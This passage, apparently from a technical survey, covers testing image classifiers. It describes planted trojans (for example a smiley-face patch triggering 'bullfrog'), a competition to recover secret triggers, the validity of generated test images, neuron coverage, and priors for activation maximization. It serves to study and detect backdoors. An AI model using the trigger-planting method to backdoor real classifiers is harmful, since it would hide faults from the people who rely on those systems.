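A tester who plants a fault in a network knows what a successful search should find. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on MNIST and another on a copy in which they had labelled 30% of the 9s as 1s. They then used DeepXplore to generate images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. By searching the training set for the images most similar to these, they correctly identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. They could check this figure without labelling the generated images because they knew which digits they had mislabelled.

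Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, turned the idea into a benchmark. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a hidden fault that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a certain trigger. The researchers planted them by training the network further on photographs that they had altered or relabelled:

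- For four patch trojans, they pasted a small picture into photographs. A smiley face, for example, triggers the answer "bullfrog".
- For four style trojans, they redrew whole photographs in a certain style. The texture of elephant skin triggers "ice cream".
- For four natural-feature trojans, they only changed the labels of photographs that already contained some object. A fork triggers "cicada".

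The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. The patch triggers produced the planted answer in 92% to 98% of validation images, the style triggers in 82% to 100%, and the natural features in 31% to 43%.

Casper and colleagues then applied nine methods of synthesizing images to each trojan's target class. Four were versions of activation maximization with constraints on how the image is drawn. They kept the best ten images per method and trojan, and showed each method's images to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

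In this test, the correct answer is the trigger, whatever the synthesized image shows. For the "cicada" output, the answer is "fork", which the tester knows before the search begins. If the search returns static, people who see no fork in it will do no better than chance, and the tester can conclude that the method failed.

No method helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style trojans. Among the versions of activation maximization, a search on the target class's output did well when a CPPN drew the image but poorly when the image was a sum of waves of different frequencies. Searches on hidden neurons were less effective than searches on the output, even though the researchers chose the ten that most increased the target class's score. They suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern of several neurons, and that any one neuron may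 also respond to irrelevant features.

With 100 people per method, each result for a single trojan has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, but people performed better and more consistently.

#### The competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition that invited new methods. People using the best earlier method had found 49% of the triggers, and the first challenge was to beat that result. One entry, RFLA-Gen2, set a new record. It retrains an image generator to produce patches that cause the planted error, while penalizing patches that resemble the target class.

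The second challenge used four more trojans whose triggers the organizers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Entrants could use any method to guess the triggers, but had no list of options.

| Entry | Method | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Finds real images that the network represents much like synthetic patches | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Searches pixels directly, with weak constraints | 3 of 4 |
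| FEUD | Searches for a trigger, then refines it with a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Measures the network's sensitivity to concepts named in words | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Retrains an image generator | 4 of 4 |

Prototype Generation is the closest to unconstrained activation maximization, adding only random shifts and distortions of the image and a small penalty on high frequencies. Its developers found that maximizing a logit tended to hide the trojan, because the ordinary features of the class produced a stronger response, so they used a different objective. A search can therefore drive the output high and still miss the fault that a tester wants to find.

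TextCAVs found all four triggers without synthesizing any images, so good diagnosis doesn't require an image. Each team in the second challenge made its own guesses, so the challenge tested the entrants' judgement as well as their methods.

#### What the verdict applies to

Planted faults measure how well a method and the people who read its images can find a certain kind of fault, not how many faults an ordinary network has. Casper and colleagues warn that planted trojans may be easier to find than real faults, because networks tend to learn a strong link between the trigger and the answer. The survey made the task easier still by giving participants eight options that included the correct trigger, whereas a tester looking for an unknown fault would have no such list.

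Success on the benchmark suggests a way to use synthesized images in testing. If an image synthesized for the "cicada" output makes a tester suspect that the output responds to forks, the tester can collect labelled photographs that contain forks and run the network on them. A photograph of a dinner plate with a fork has an expected label, so the network fails the test if it classifies the photograph as "cicada".

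## How often generated test inputs are valid

Collecting and labelling photographs for every suspected fault is slow, so researchers have written programs that generate test images. Most of these programs start from a labelled seed or use a model of real images, and testers assume that each result still shows the intended class. The studies below check that assumption for these programs, but not for pure activation maximization, which starts from random pixels and uses no model of real images. Its share of valid images is probably far lower than the percentages reported here. The problem with coverage still applies to it, because the coverage formula doesn't depend on where an image came from.

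### Validity, realism and label preservation

A conventional program often checks its inputs. A square-root function, for example, can raise an error when it receives a negative number. An animal classifier, by contrast, accepts any array of the right size and names an animal even for a photograph of a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently give a label from the network's domain.

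An input's validity does not depend on how realistic it is. A heavily edited picture of a dog may look nothing like a photograph, but it is valid if the dog is still easy to recognize. The photograph of the car is realistic but invalid for the animal classifier.

Label preservation means that the image still shows its intended class. If a generator starts from a 5 and produces a clear 1, a classifier that answers "1" is right, but a tester who kept the label "5" records an error.

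| Image | Intended class | Valid | Realistic | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude but legible 5 | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sharp, natural-looking 1 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Photograph of a car, for an animal classifier | Dog | No | Yes | No |
| Static | 5 | No | No | No |

An image that preserves its label is always valid, since a person can see the intended class in it. However, a valid image may not preserve its label, and a realistic image may be neither valid nor correctly labelled.

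A generated image can also keep its label when it no longer shows anything. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran DeepXplore and DeepTest, a similar program for driving systems. Many of the road scenes they generated were completely white, yet each kept its seed's steering angle as the expected answer.

### What people recognized

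Riccio and Tonella compared five test input generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of a seed to cause an error and raise neuron coverage. Sinvad changes numbers inside an image generator, as does Feature Perturbations, the method of Dunn and colleagues. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing, moves the drawing's control points and turns the result back into pixels.

The images came from three tasks: MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Each generator produced 100 images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, except that DeepJanus produced none for ImageNet because it had no suitable way to represent photographs. All the digits were meant to show a 5, and all the ImageNet images a pizza. The classifier assigned every image to another class, so a tester who trusted the intended labels would have counted each one as a classifier error.

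Two people from a pool of 220 recruited online judged each image. For the digit tasks, they chose one of the ten digits or answered that the image showed none. For ImageNet, they chose between the intended class, the classifier's answer, another real-world object and no real-world object. Riccio and Tonella dropped an image if one person considered it valid and the other didn't. The table's last column combines the previous two to give the share of images that were both valid and correctly labelled.

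| Task | Generator | Valid | Valid images that kept their label | Valid with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 74% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 60% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
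| SVHN | Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two assessors agreed on the validity of 914 of the 1,080 images and judged 819 of those (90%) valid. But an apparent error on a valid image isn't necessarily real, because the image may no longer match its original label. Of the 366 house numbers on which the assessors agreed, only about 114 were valid and still showed a 5. The classifier may well have been right about many of the others. The clearest case is Sinvad's house numbers, of which 90% were valid, but only 9% of the valid ones kept their label.

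Excluding the disputed images also makes the generators look better. If two people cannot agree that an image shows a digit at all, a person probably cannot label it confidently. Counting all 166 disputed images as invalid lowers the share of valid images from 90% to 76% overall, and from 60% to 30% for Sinvad's ImageNet pictures. Most of the disputes concerned house numbers, which may be partly because the original photographs are small and often cluttered.

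The generators failed in different ways. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some seeds almost entirely white or black. DLFuzz made slight changes and had the highest validity, but small changes can't take a search far from its seeds. Sinvad explores more widely. Riccio and Tonella suspect it did badly on the harder tasks because nothing keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. Feature Perturbations does limit these values. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere because they come from one intended class per task and 20 ImageNet images per generator.

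### Checking validity automatically

Asking people about every image defeats much of the purpose of automatic generation, so testers use validators, programs that judge whether an image is valid. A common type measures how well another network can rebuild the image. That network is usually a variational autoencoder, or VAE. One half, the encoder, compresses an image x into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers. The other half, the decoder, turns a sample from that distribution back into an image x̂. The validator accepts x if

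‖x − x̂‖² ≤ τ,

where τ is a threshold. Developers train the VAE on the same images as the classifier, in the hope that it will rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

Riccio and Tonella tested two validators of this type. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on training images and sets τ so that only a small, chosen share of such images would have errors above it. DAIV measures how probable the original image is under the decoder's output, and sets its threshold by comparing the training images with an unrelated collection, such as pictures of clothing when the task is reading digits.

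Both methods respond to details that may not matter to people. MNIST digits have a black background, and DeepXplore and DLFuzz often add faint grey to it. People can still read the digit, but the VAE rebuilds the background poorly, so the validator may reject the image. With ImageNet, the validator may instead accept images that people don't recognize as an object. A VAE trained on such varied photographs learns so many edges and textures that it can rebuild almost anything, including a patchwork of photographic fragments.

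Averaged over all the tests, the validators agreed with people on 78% of images. But of the 95 images that people judged invalid, out of 914, SelfOracle rejected only 29. All 29 were house numbers from DeepJanus, and SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 DeepJanus house numbers in the comparison, including 46 that people considered valid. On MNIST and ImageNet, neither validator rejected any of the 25 images that people judged invalid.

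#### Likelihood under a generative model

A validator can instead use a model that assigns a probability density p(x) to every image, and reject an image when p(x) is low. Some models calculate the density one pixel at a time, as

p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) …,

where each factor is the density of one pixel value given all the earlier ones. PixelCNN++ is a model of this type.

However, a VAE can assign a high density to images unlike its training data. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) point out in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, can assign a higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They chose their datasets to avoid this known problem.

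A simple model shows that a threshold on density alone can accept images unlike any in the training data. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 pixel values varies independently around its average, with a Gaussian distribution and a variance of 1. A typical image then has a squared distance of about 3,072 from the average image. The density at the average image is e¹⁵³⁶ times as high as at a typical one, although almost no image drawn from the model looks like the average. If the average is plain grey, a blank picture has the highest density. Real generative models are much more complex than this one.

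#### Distance in feature space

A third kind of validator compares features, the activations inside a network, instead of pixels. DeepSVDD learns to map training images close to a centre c and accepts an image if

‖φ(x) − c‖ ≤ R,

where φ(x) is the image's list of features and R is the radius of a sphere around the centre. The usual setting leaves up to 10% of the training images outside.

One sphere fits a varied dataset badly. Pizzas, dogs and bridges may form separate clusters. A sphere large enough to contain them all also contains much of the space between them, while a smaller one excludes some valid photographs.

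A validator that measures distance using a model's activations can also fail on model metamers, which are images that are often unrecognizable to people but produce nearly the same activations as a photograph. It would measure almost the same distance for the metamer as for the photograph, so it would accept both or reject both.

### Learning validity from people

Since validity depends on human recognition, a validator can learn directly from human judgements. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues did this in *DEEPNAQQAL* with the images that Riccio and Tonella had collected for the two digit tasks and with 480 newly generated ImageNet pictures, which 96 people labelled. They took VGG16, already trained on ImageNet, and replaced its output layer with one that classifies images as valid or invalid. They trained only the newly added layers, using 70% of the images, and tested on the rest.

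They compared the result, DeepNaqqal, with six other validators. Three were general models that can interpret images: the openly available LLaVA and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. These three received a written definition of validity but no examples. The table gives the share of test images on which each validator agreed with people.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
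| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |

DeepNaqqal came first on all three tasks, but most of the images were valid, which inflates these figures. By Riccio and Tonella's counts, a program that accepted every image would agree with people on about 96% of the MNIST images and 81% of the SVHN images. On both tasks, that is better than all six methods DeepNaqqal was compared with. DeepNaqqal beats such a program by about two percentage points on MNIST and five on SVHN.

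It learned to recognize some invalid images. When Maryam and colleagues trained and tested it only on DeepXplore's MNIST images, its verdicts matched people's 98% of the time, compared with about 81% if every image were accepted as valid.

Images from an unfamiliar generator are a harder test. They are also more relevant to activation maximization, because none of the training images came from it. Maryam and colleagues left out one generator at a time during training and tested DeepNaqqal on that generator's images. Its average agreement was 96.0% on MNIST and 81.9% on SVHN, only slightly above the 95.9% and 81.0% it would have reached by accepting every image.

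The averages combine cases where DeepNaqqal did better than accepting every image with cases where it did worse. For house numbers from DeepJanus, its verdicts matched people's on 73.7% of images, against 60.5% for accepting everything. For those from DLFuzz, they matched on 84.9%, against 95.9%, because DeepNaqqal rejected images that people could read. GPT-5.1 made this kind of mistake more often. People judged all of DLFuzz's MNIST digits valid, but GPT-5.1 accepted only 26.3% of them.

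DeepNaqqal needs few human labels, which are expensive. Using only 10% of the training data lowered its agreement by 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, 3.3 on SVHN and 2.8 on ImageNet. These small losses are also hard to interpret because a high share of the images are valid.

DeepNaqqal checks whether an image is valid but not whether it still matches its label, so it could correctly accept a sharp 1 that the tester has labelled 5. Because it is an image classifier, a search for images that raise its "valid" output could probably find unrecognizable ones that it accepts, as such searches do with other classifiers.

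### How invalid images raise coverage

A tester who leaves invalid images in a test set may overestimate how thorough the tests are. Dola and colleagues examined DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which combines an ordinary run of the network with symbolic reasoning about which inputs would activate other neurons. They ran all three on four MNIST and four SVHN classifiers, and a VAE classified an average of 42% of the generated images as invalid.

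The share of valid inputs varied widely. On MNIST, more than 90% of DeepXplore's inputs were valid when it covered part of the image with a rectangle, but less than 1% were valid when it added small black squares. The VAE classified all of DeepConcolic's inputs as invalid.

These figures are based on the VAE's classifications, which can differ greatly from people's. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's digits for three of the MNIST classifiers and less than 1% for the fourth. When Dola and colleagues used PixelCNN++ instead, it rejected all of DLFuzz's digits. The people in Riccio and Tonella's study rejected none, although they saw images from a different run. The 42% average is therefore weak evidence of how many images people would fail to recognize.

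The effect on coverage is easiest to follow in LeNet-1, a digit classifier with only 52 neurons. The first 100 DeepXplore images that the VAE accepted activated 36 of them, for a neuron coverage of 0.692. The first 100 that it rejected activated 35. Together, the two sets activated 42, which raised coverage to 0.808. A tester who counted all 200 images would include six neurons that only the rejected images activated.

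Adding the rejected images doesn't always increase coverage. With DLFuzz, they activated no neurons beyond the 24 that the accepted images had activated. Across all networks, programs and four measures of coverage, the rejected images reached at least as much coverage as the accepted ones in 72% of comparisons. This figure overstates the pattern because a third of the comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no accepted images.

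Conventional programs are less vulnerable to this problem. Their developers usually keep the code that handles invalid inputs separate from the main code, so an invalid input mostly covers the error-handling code. A neural network has no such division, and an image of static passes through the same neurons as a photograph. An unconstrained search for inactive neurons is therefore especially prone to inflating coverage, whatever share of its images is valid.

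Dola and colleagues also tried to prevent invalid images by adding the VAE's estimate of an image's probability to DeepXplore's objective:

original objective + λ p(x),

where λ sets how much the estimate counts. The altered program produced 5.6 times as many accepted images for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN, with coverage at least as high. The average time to produce one fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. The VAE that guided the search also judged the results, so these gains don't establish that people would recognize more of the images.

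### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether coverage is worth raising at all. They modified two standard methods of making adversarial examples so that the search also activated more neurons. For one of them, the search looks for a change δ to image x that minimizes

α L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ Σ D(a_l(x + δ), U).

The first term falls as the network's output moves away from the correct label, and the second keeps the change small. In the third, a_l is the activity in layer l, U is perfectly even activity, and D measures the difference between them. A larger λ therefore spreads activity over more neurons.

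Researchers generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, using eight networks that read digits, classified small photographs or steered cars. They calculated how coverage correlated with the share of images the network got wrong, which they treated as the rate of detected defects. Only 2 of 64 correlations were strong and positive, while 33 were negative.

As λ rose from 0 to 100,000, the average error rate fell from 65% to 35%. Part of that fall is expected, because a larger λ makes causing an error less important to the search. Most of the correlations were weak, and the average across networks was within about 0.1 of zero for seven of the eight combinations of attack and activation threshold. The data better support the claim that coverage is a poor guide to errors than the abstract's stronger claim that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress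 that they found a lack of correlation and did not study causes.

They measured the naturalness of the photographs and road scenes with the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance. Higher coverage was associated with a worse Fréchet distance in 24 of 32 comparisons, although many of the results were not statistically significant. No people rated the images. The Inception Score is a particularly doubtful measure here because fooling images can also score well on it.

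Raising coverage also skewed the classifier's predictions. The researchers took 300 images of digits, 30 of each digit, that a network had classified correctly. After they changed the images to raise coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of them as 8s. Real 8s tend to activate more neurons in that network than other digits do, so pushing an image towards "8" is an easy way to raise coverage.

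*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that coverage-guided programs probably find faults because they search for adversarial examples, rather than because coverage guides them. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues re-examined a study by Yan and colleagues that had found a coverage-driven method less effective than gradient-based ones.

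Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, proposed an alternative to neuron coverage that measures how activity is distributed across a layer instead of counting neurons one by one. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) objects that this measure can fall when a tester adds a test and can change with the order of the tests. Neuron coverage has neither problem, since a neuron stays covered once a test has activated it. Because the link between coverage and errors is still unsettled, testers have little reason to treat a high score as evidence that a network is reliable.

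Dola and colleagues suggest separating input validation from classification, which a network's neurons now handle together. A validator would check each image before it reached the classifier and return an error for any it labeled invalid. Testers would measure the classifier's coverage using only images that pass, and would test the validator on a much wider range. They would then use static to test whether the validator rejects invalid images.

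## Constraining the search to plausible images

Validators reject invalid images after a search has produced them. The search itself can avoid many such images if it rewards plausibility as well as the unit's response, as Dola and colleagues did when they added an estimate of an image's probability to DeepXplore's objective. In activation maximization, the usual form is

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)],

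where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. Researchers call anything that steers a search towards images resembling real ones a prior. A penalty is one kind of prior, and others limit how the search can draw the image.

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives a reading of this objective in terms of probability. Let a(x) be the logarithm of the network's probability for class y, and let R(x) be −log p(x), where p(x) is the density of image x among real images. Then

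a(x) − R(x) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) = log p(x, y),

and the search looks for the image that is most probable together with class y. Nobody knows p(x) for photographs, so every prior in use replaces it with a simple rule or with a model learned from data.

### Smoothness penalties and blurring

Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so many priors penalize the differences between them. A simple version is

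R(x) = λ Σ (x_i − x_j)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a row of five pixels, the alternating pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 costs 4λ. A sharp edge, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, costs λ, and a gradual slope, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, costs only 0.25λ. The penalty suppresses static, but it also favours blurred edges over sharp ones. *Feature Visualization* lists this loss of genuine edges as a drawback of the whole family.

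The search can instead blur the image slightly at every step:

x ← r(x) + η ∂a/∂x,

where r is the blur. Blurring weakens fine waves more than coarse ones. Suppose it keeps 99% of a coarse wave and 50% of a fine one, and the gradient adds 1 to the strength of each at every step. The coarse wave levels off at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and the fine wave at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. A bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness, preserves edges better than an ordinary blur.

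These priors correct the relation between nearby pixels but not the arrangement of the whole picture. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that an image for "bell pepper" may still show several scattered pieces of pepper. A search that changes individual pixels can easily add another patch of shiny green skin, but it cannot easily arrange the patches into one pepper. Starting from an average of training photographs, or concentrating the changes near the centre, helps somewhat but gives the researcher more settings to tune.

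### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

Another approach is to require a strong response even when the image moves slightly. The search then maximizes

the average of a(τ(x)) over random transformations τ,

and in practice it draws a new transformation at each step.

A linear unit whose weights alternate between 1 and −1 along a row responds strongly to the same alternating pattern. Shifting the pattern by one pixel reverses the response, so the response averages to about zero over random shifts. A bar 20 pixels wide, by contrast, hardly changes when it moves by one pixel.

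Random shifts also weaken the checkerboard patterns that convolutional layers put into the gradient. In the earlier example, the gradient alternated between 2 and 1. If the image shifts by one pixel in half of the steps, the gradient at each pixel averages 1.5.

*Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps for most of its images. At each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Even small transformations seemed very effective, especially when combined with a prior against high frequencies.

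### Two pixels with a different budget

In the two-pixel example, the search could return any image of length 1. It returned (0.94, −0.34), a bright pixel beside a dark one, although class A brightens both pixels on average. The unit's weights are w = Σ⁻¹d, where d = (1, 0.8) is the class pattern and Σ describes how images vary within a class.

Now replace the limit on length with xᵀΣ⁻¹x ≤ 1. For two pixels,

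xᵀΣ⁻¹x = c²/1.9 + k²/0.1,

where c = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 is the brightness common to both pixels and k = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 is the contrast between them. Contrast uses up 19 times as much of the budget as the same amount of common brightness, because images vary 19 times less in that direction.

At the best image, the gradient of the response w·x has to point the same way as the gradient of the budget, so w = 2μΣ⁻¹x for some positive number μ. Multiplying both sides by Σ shows that x is proportional to Σw, which equals d. Using the whole budget gives

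x* = d / √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d) ≈ (0.97, 0.78).

This is the class pattern, with both pixels bright, and the unit's response to it is 1.03. The earlier winner, (0.94, −0.34), measures 8.3 under the new budget, which exceeds the limit. Scaling it down to fit reduces the response to 0.54.

The classifier's weights are the same in both searches, so the difference comes only from the budget. A penalty works equally well. With R(x) = ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, the best image is exactly d. For Gaussian images centred on grey with covariance Σ, this R(x) equals −log p(x) up to a constant. But photographs are not Gaussian, and a covariance matrix does not contain the information needed to tell which arrangements of edges look like a dog.

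### Changing the path of the search

Some methods change only the steps that the search takes. For example, blurring the gradient instead of the image slows the growth of fine detail but doesn't limit it. With the same numbers as before, the fine wave gains 0.5 at each step and reaches 100 after 200 steps, whereas blurring the image would have held it at 2.

Searching in Fourier space also changes the path. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. The search adjusts a list of numbers z, one for each wave, and draws the image as

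x = F⁻¹(s ⊙ z),

where s multiplies each wave by a fixed amount and F⁻¹ adds the waves up into pixels. The factor s enters twice, once when the program computes the gradient with respect to z and again when it turns the new z into an image. Each wave therefore changes s² times as fast as it would otherwise. If s is proportional to 1/f, where f is the wave's frequency, then the speed falls as 1/f², just as the power of the waves does in photographs. One step then acts roughly like an ordinary step with the gradient multiplied by Σ.

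Every image remains available, so the highest point of the objective stays where it was. Suppose the two-pixel search maximizes w·x − ½‖x‖², which is highest at x = w, or (1.47, −0.53). Starting from uniform grey, (0, 0), with a step size of 0.5, the two kinds of search produce these images:

| Steps | Ordinary gradient | Gradient multiplied by Σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.74, −0.26) | (0.50, 0.40) |
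| 10 | (1.47, −0.53) | (0.87, 0.07) |
| 100 | (1.47, −0.53) | (1.47, −0.52) |

The altered search produces the class pattern at half strength after one step, but by 100 steps it has produced almost the same misleading contrast as the ordinary search. How natural its image looks therefore depends on when the researcher stops the search.

A deep network's objective has many peaks, so a different search path can also lead to a different peak. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether searching in Fourier space leads to a different peak or only saves time. Its searches kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that they had not reached a peak. But even without any other priors, searching in Fourier space still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

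Zhu and Cangelosi combined a Fourier search with random transformations and applied the method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four produced red-and-black spotted patterns for the "ladybug" output. MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to repeat the same motif many times. The transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear boundaries.

### Fixing the strength of each wave

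Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, looked into why Fourier searches do badly on newer networks. They made ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 class outputs and averaged their frequency spectra. The images had far more energy in high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. Images from older networks such as VGG did not show this excess.

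Their method, MACO, makes such an excess impossible at each step of the search. Every wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its crests fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their averages across real photographs and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax of the average of a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))).

The transformations τ are random crops, which keep about a quarter of the image on average, and a little added noise.

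Unlike a change of path, MACO changes which images are allowed. In the two-pixel example, fixing the magnitudes of the common brightness and the contrast at their standard deviations, √1.9 and √0.1, leaves only their signs to optimize. The best choice is positive for both, which gives (1.20, 0.75), close in direction to the class pattern. The constraint is much weaker for photographs. Scrambling a photograph's phases leaves every magnitude unchanged but turns the picture into a cloudy texture, so an image with natural magnitudes can still be unrecognizable.

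Fel and colleagues made images for 500 class outputs of each of three networks and showed them to six other classifiers. On average, the classifiers chose the target class for 81% of MACO's images from FlexiViT, 64% from ViT and 91% from ResNetV2. For the Fourier method of *Feature Visualization*, the averages were between 38% and 40%. So MACO's images contain more of the features that different networks share. The Fréchet distance from real photographs improved much less, falling from 250 to 231 for FlexiViT.

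Making the images more plausible also lowered activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and the noise, the average logit rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the Fréchet distance worsened from 208 to 325. A constrained search may therefore fail to push an inactive neuron above a tester's threshold even when an unconstrained search would succeed.

### Searching inside an image generator

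A network trained to draw pictures can serve as a much stronger prior. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a code h, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. The search became

h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖],

with λ = 0.005. The gradient runs from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code. The search also kept each number in the code within a range based on the values that real photographs produce.

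The generator had learned to reverse the sixth layer of CaffeNet. It was trained to reproduce a photograph's pixels and features, and to produce images that another network could not tell from real ones. Changing one number in the code can alter many pixels together, so the search can produce a whole object instead of assembling it pixel by pixel. Generators trained to reverse earlier convolutional layers tended to produce repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suspect this is because each number in those codes represents only a small part of the image.

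The results looked more realistic than those of all earlier methods, although the researchers had picked the settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was. A tester therefore can't use a high activation as a sign that an image is recognizable.

#### Separating the network from the generator

Realistic images might reflect the generator's training more than the network under test. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by training three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. To make the copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third.

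They used the same generator throughout. Searches on the altered classes produced cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, while searches on the ordinary classes often produced coherent, natural-looking objects. The network under test therefore determined these properties, at least partly. The experiment covers only distortions the generator could draw, and all three networks had CaffeNet's design. Image quality fell on GoogLeNet and ResNet, either because they differed from the network the generator had learned to reverse or because they were deeper.

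Some images showed only part of an object. Searches for dog breeds, for example, often produced patches of fur. The researchers suspected that the training photographs were the cause, since only 3% of those labelled "tabby cat" and 2% of those labelled "school bus" showed the object in a standard view. They moved the standard-view photographs into new classes and trained another network. For the new classes, the search produced a standing cat and a whole bus.

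Images made with a generator can still be hard for people to classify, as those from the ordinary ResNet50 were in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*.

### Diffusion models

More recent searches use a diffusion model as the generator. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for the words that make Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, draw pictures that strongly activate the target unit. A language model, BERT, fills in the blanks of a fixed sentence, and a list of numbers influences which words it picks. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the completed sentence, and the classifier processes it. The search then computes the gradient of the target unit's activation back through the classifier, Stable Diffusion and BERT, and uses it to adjust the numbers.

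That gradient was too weak by itself, so the researchers added a term that rewards BERT for reusing words that had worked well. They tested the method on 30 ImageNet classes, generating 100 images for each. With the extra term, an average of about 75 images per class activated the target output, compared with 12 without it. A prompt containing only the class name reached 65.

The optimized words helped mainly when the classifier relied on something other than the object. For 15 classes with spurious features, such as a typical background, they raised the average from 43 to 63. For 15 classes with features that belong to the object, the averages were 86 and 88. Results varied greatly between classes, so the difference between 86 and 88 means little.

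*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* objects that words cannot describe everything a hidden unit responds to, such as a particular fine texture. Its own method, EnergyDPS, guides the diffusion model without a prompt. It aims to draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x)),

where p is the diffusion model's distribution of images, s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly the activation counts. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished picture. The program computes the unit's activation for this prediction and moves the unfinished picture along the gradient.

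EnergyDPS therefore returns a range of images instead of the single best one. In the two-pixel example, if p is Gaussian, centred on grey with covariance Σ, and s(x) = w·x, the samples would ideally have mean βΣw = βd and the same covariance Σ. At β = 1, this is the distribution of class A.

The paper compares EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, an earlier method that searches over prompts. All three produced images for 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, at similar levels of activation. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, DiffExplainer 1.95 and MACO 1.92. The comparison is preliminary because there were so few raters. The ratings also can't establish whether the images are right, because nobody knows the true meaning of these features.

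### What a prior adds and hides

A prior can add features to an image even when they don't affect the unit's response. For example, a unit with two input pixels and weights (1, 0) responds only to the first pixel. Under the length limit, the best image is (1, 0), which correctly shows that the second pixel doesn't matter. Under the constraint xᵀΣ⁻¹x ≤ 1, the best image is Σw = (1, 0.9). The second pixel is bright only because the two pixels usually brighten together.

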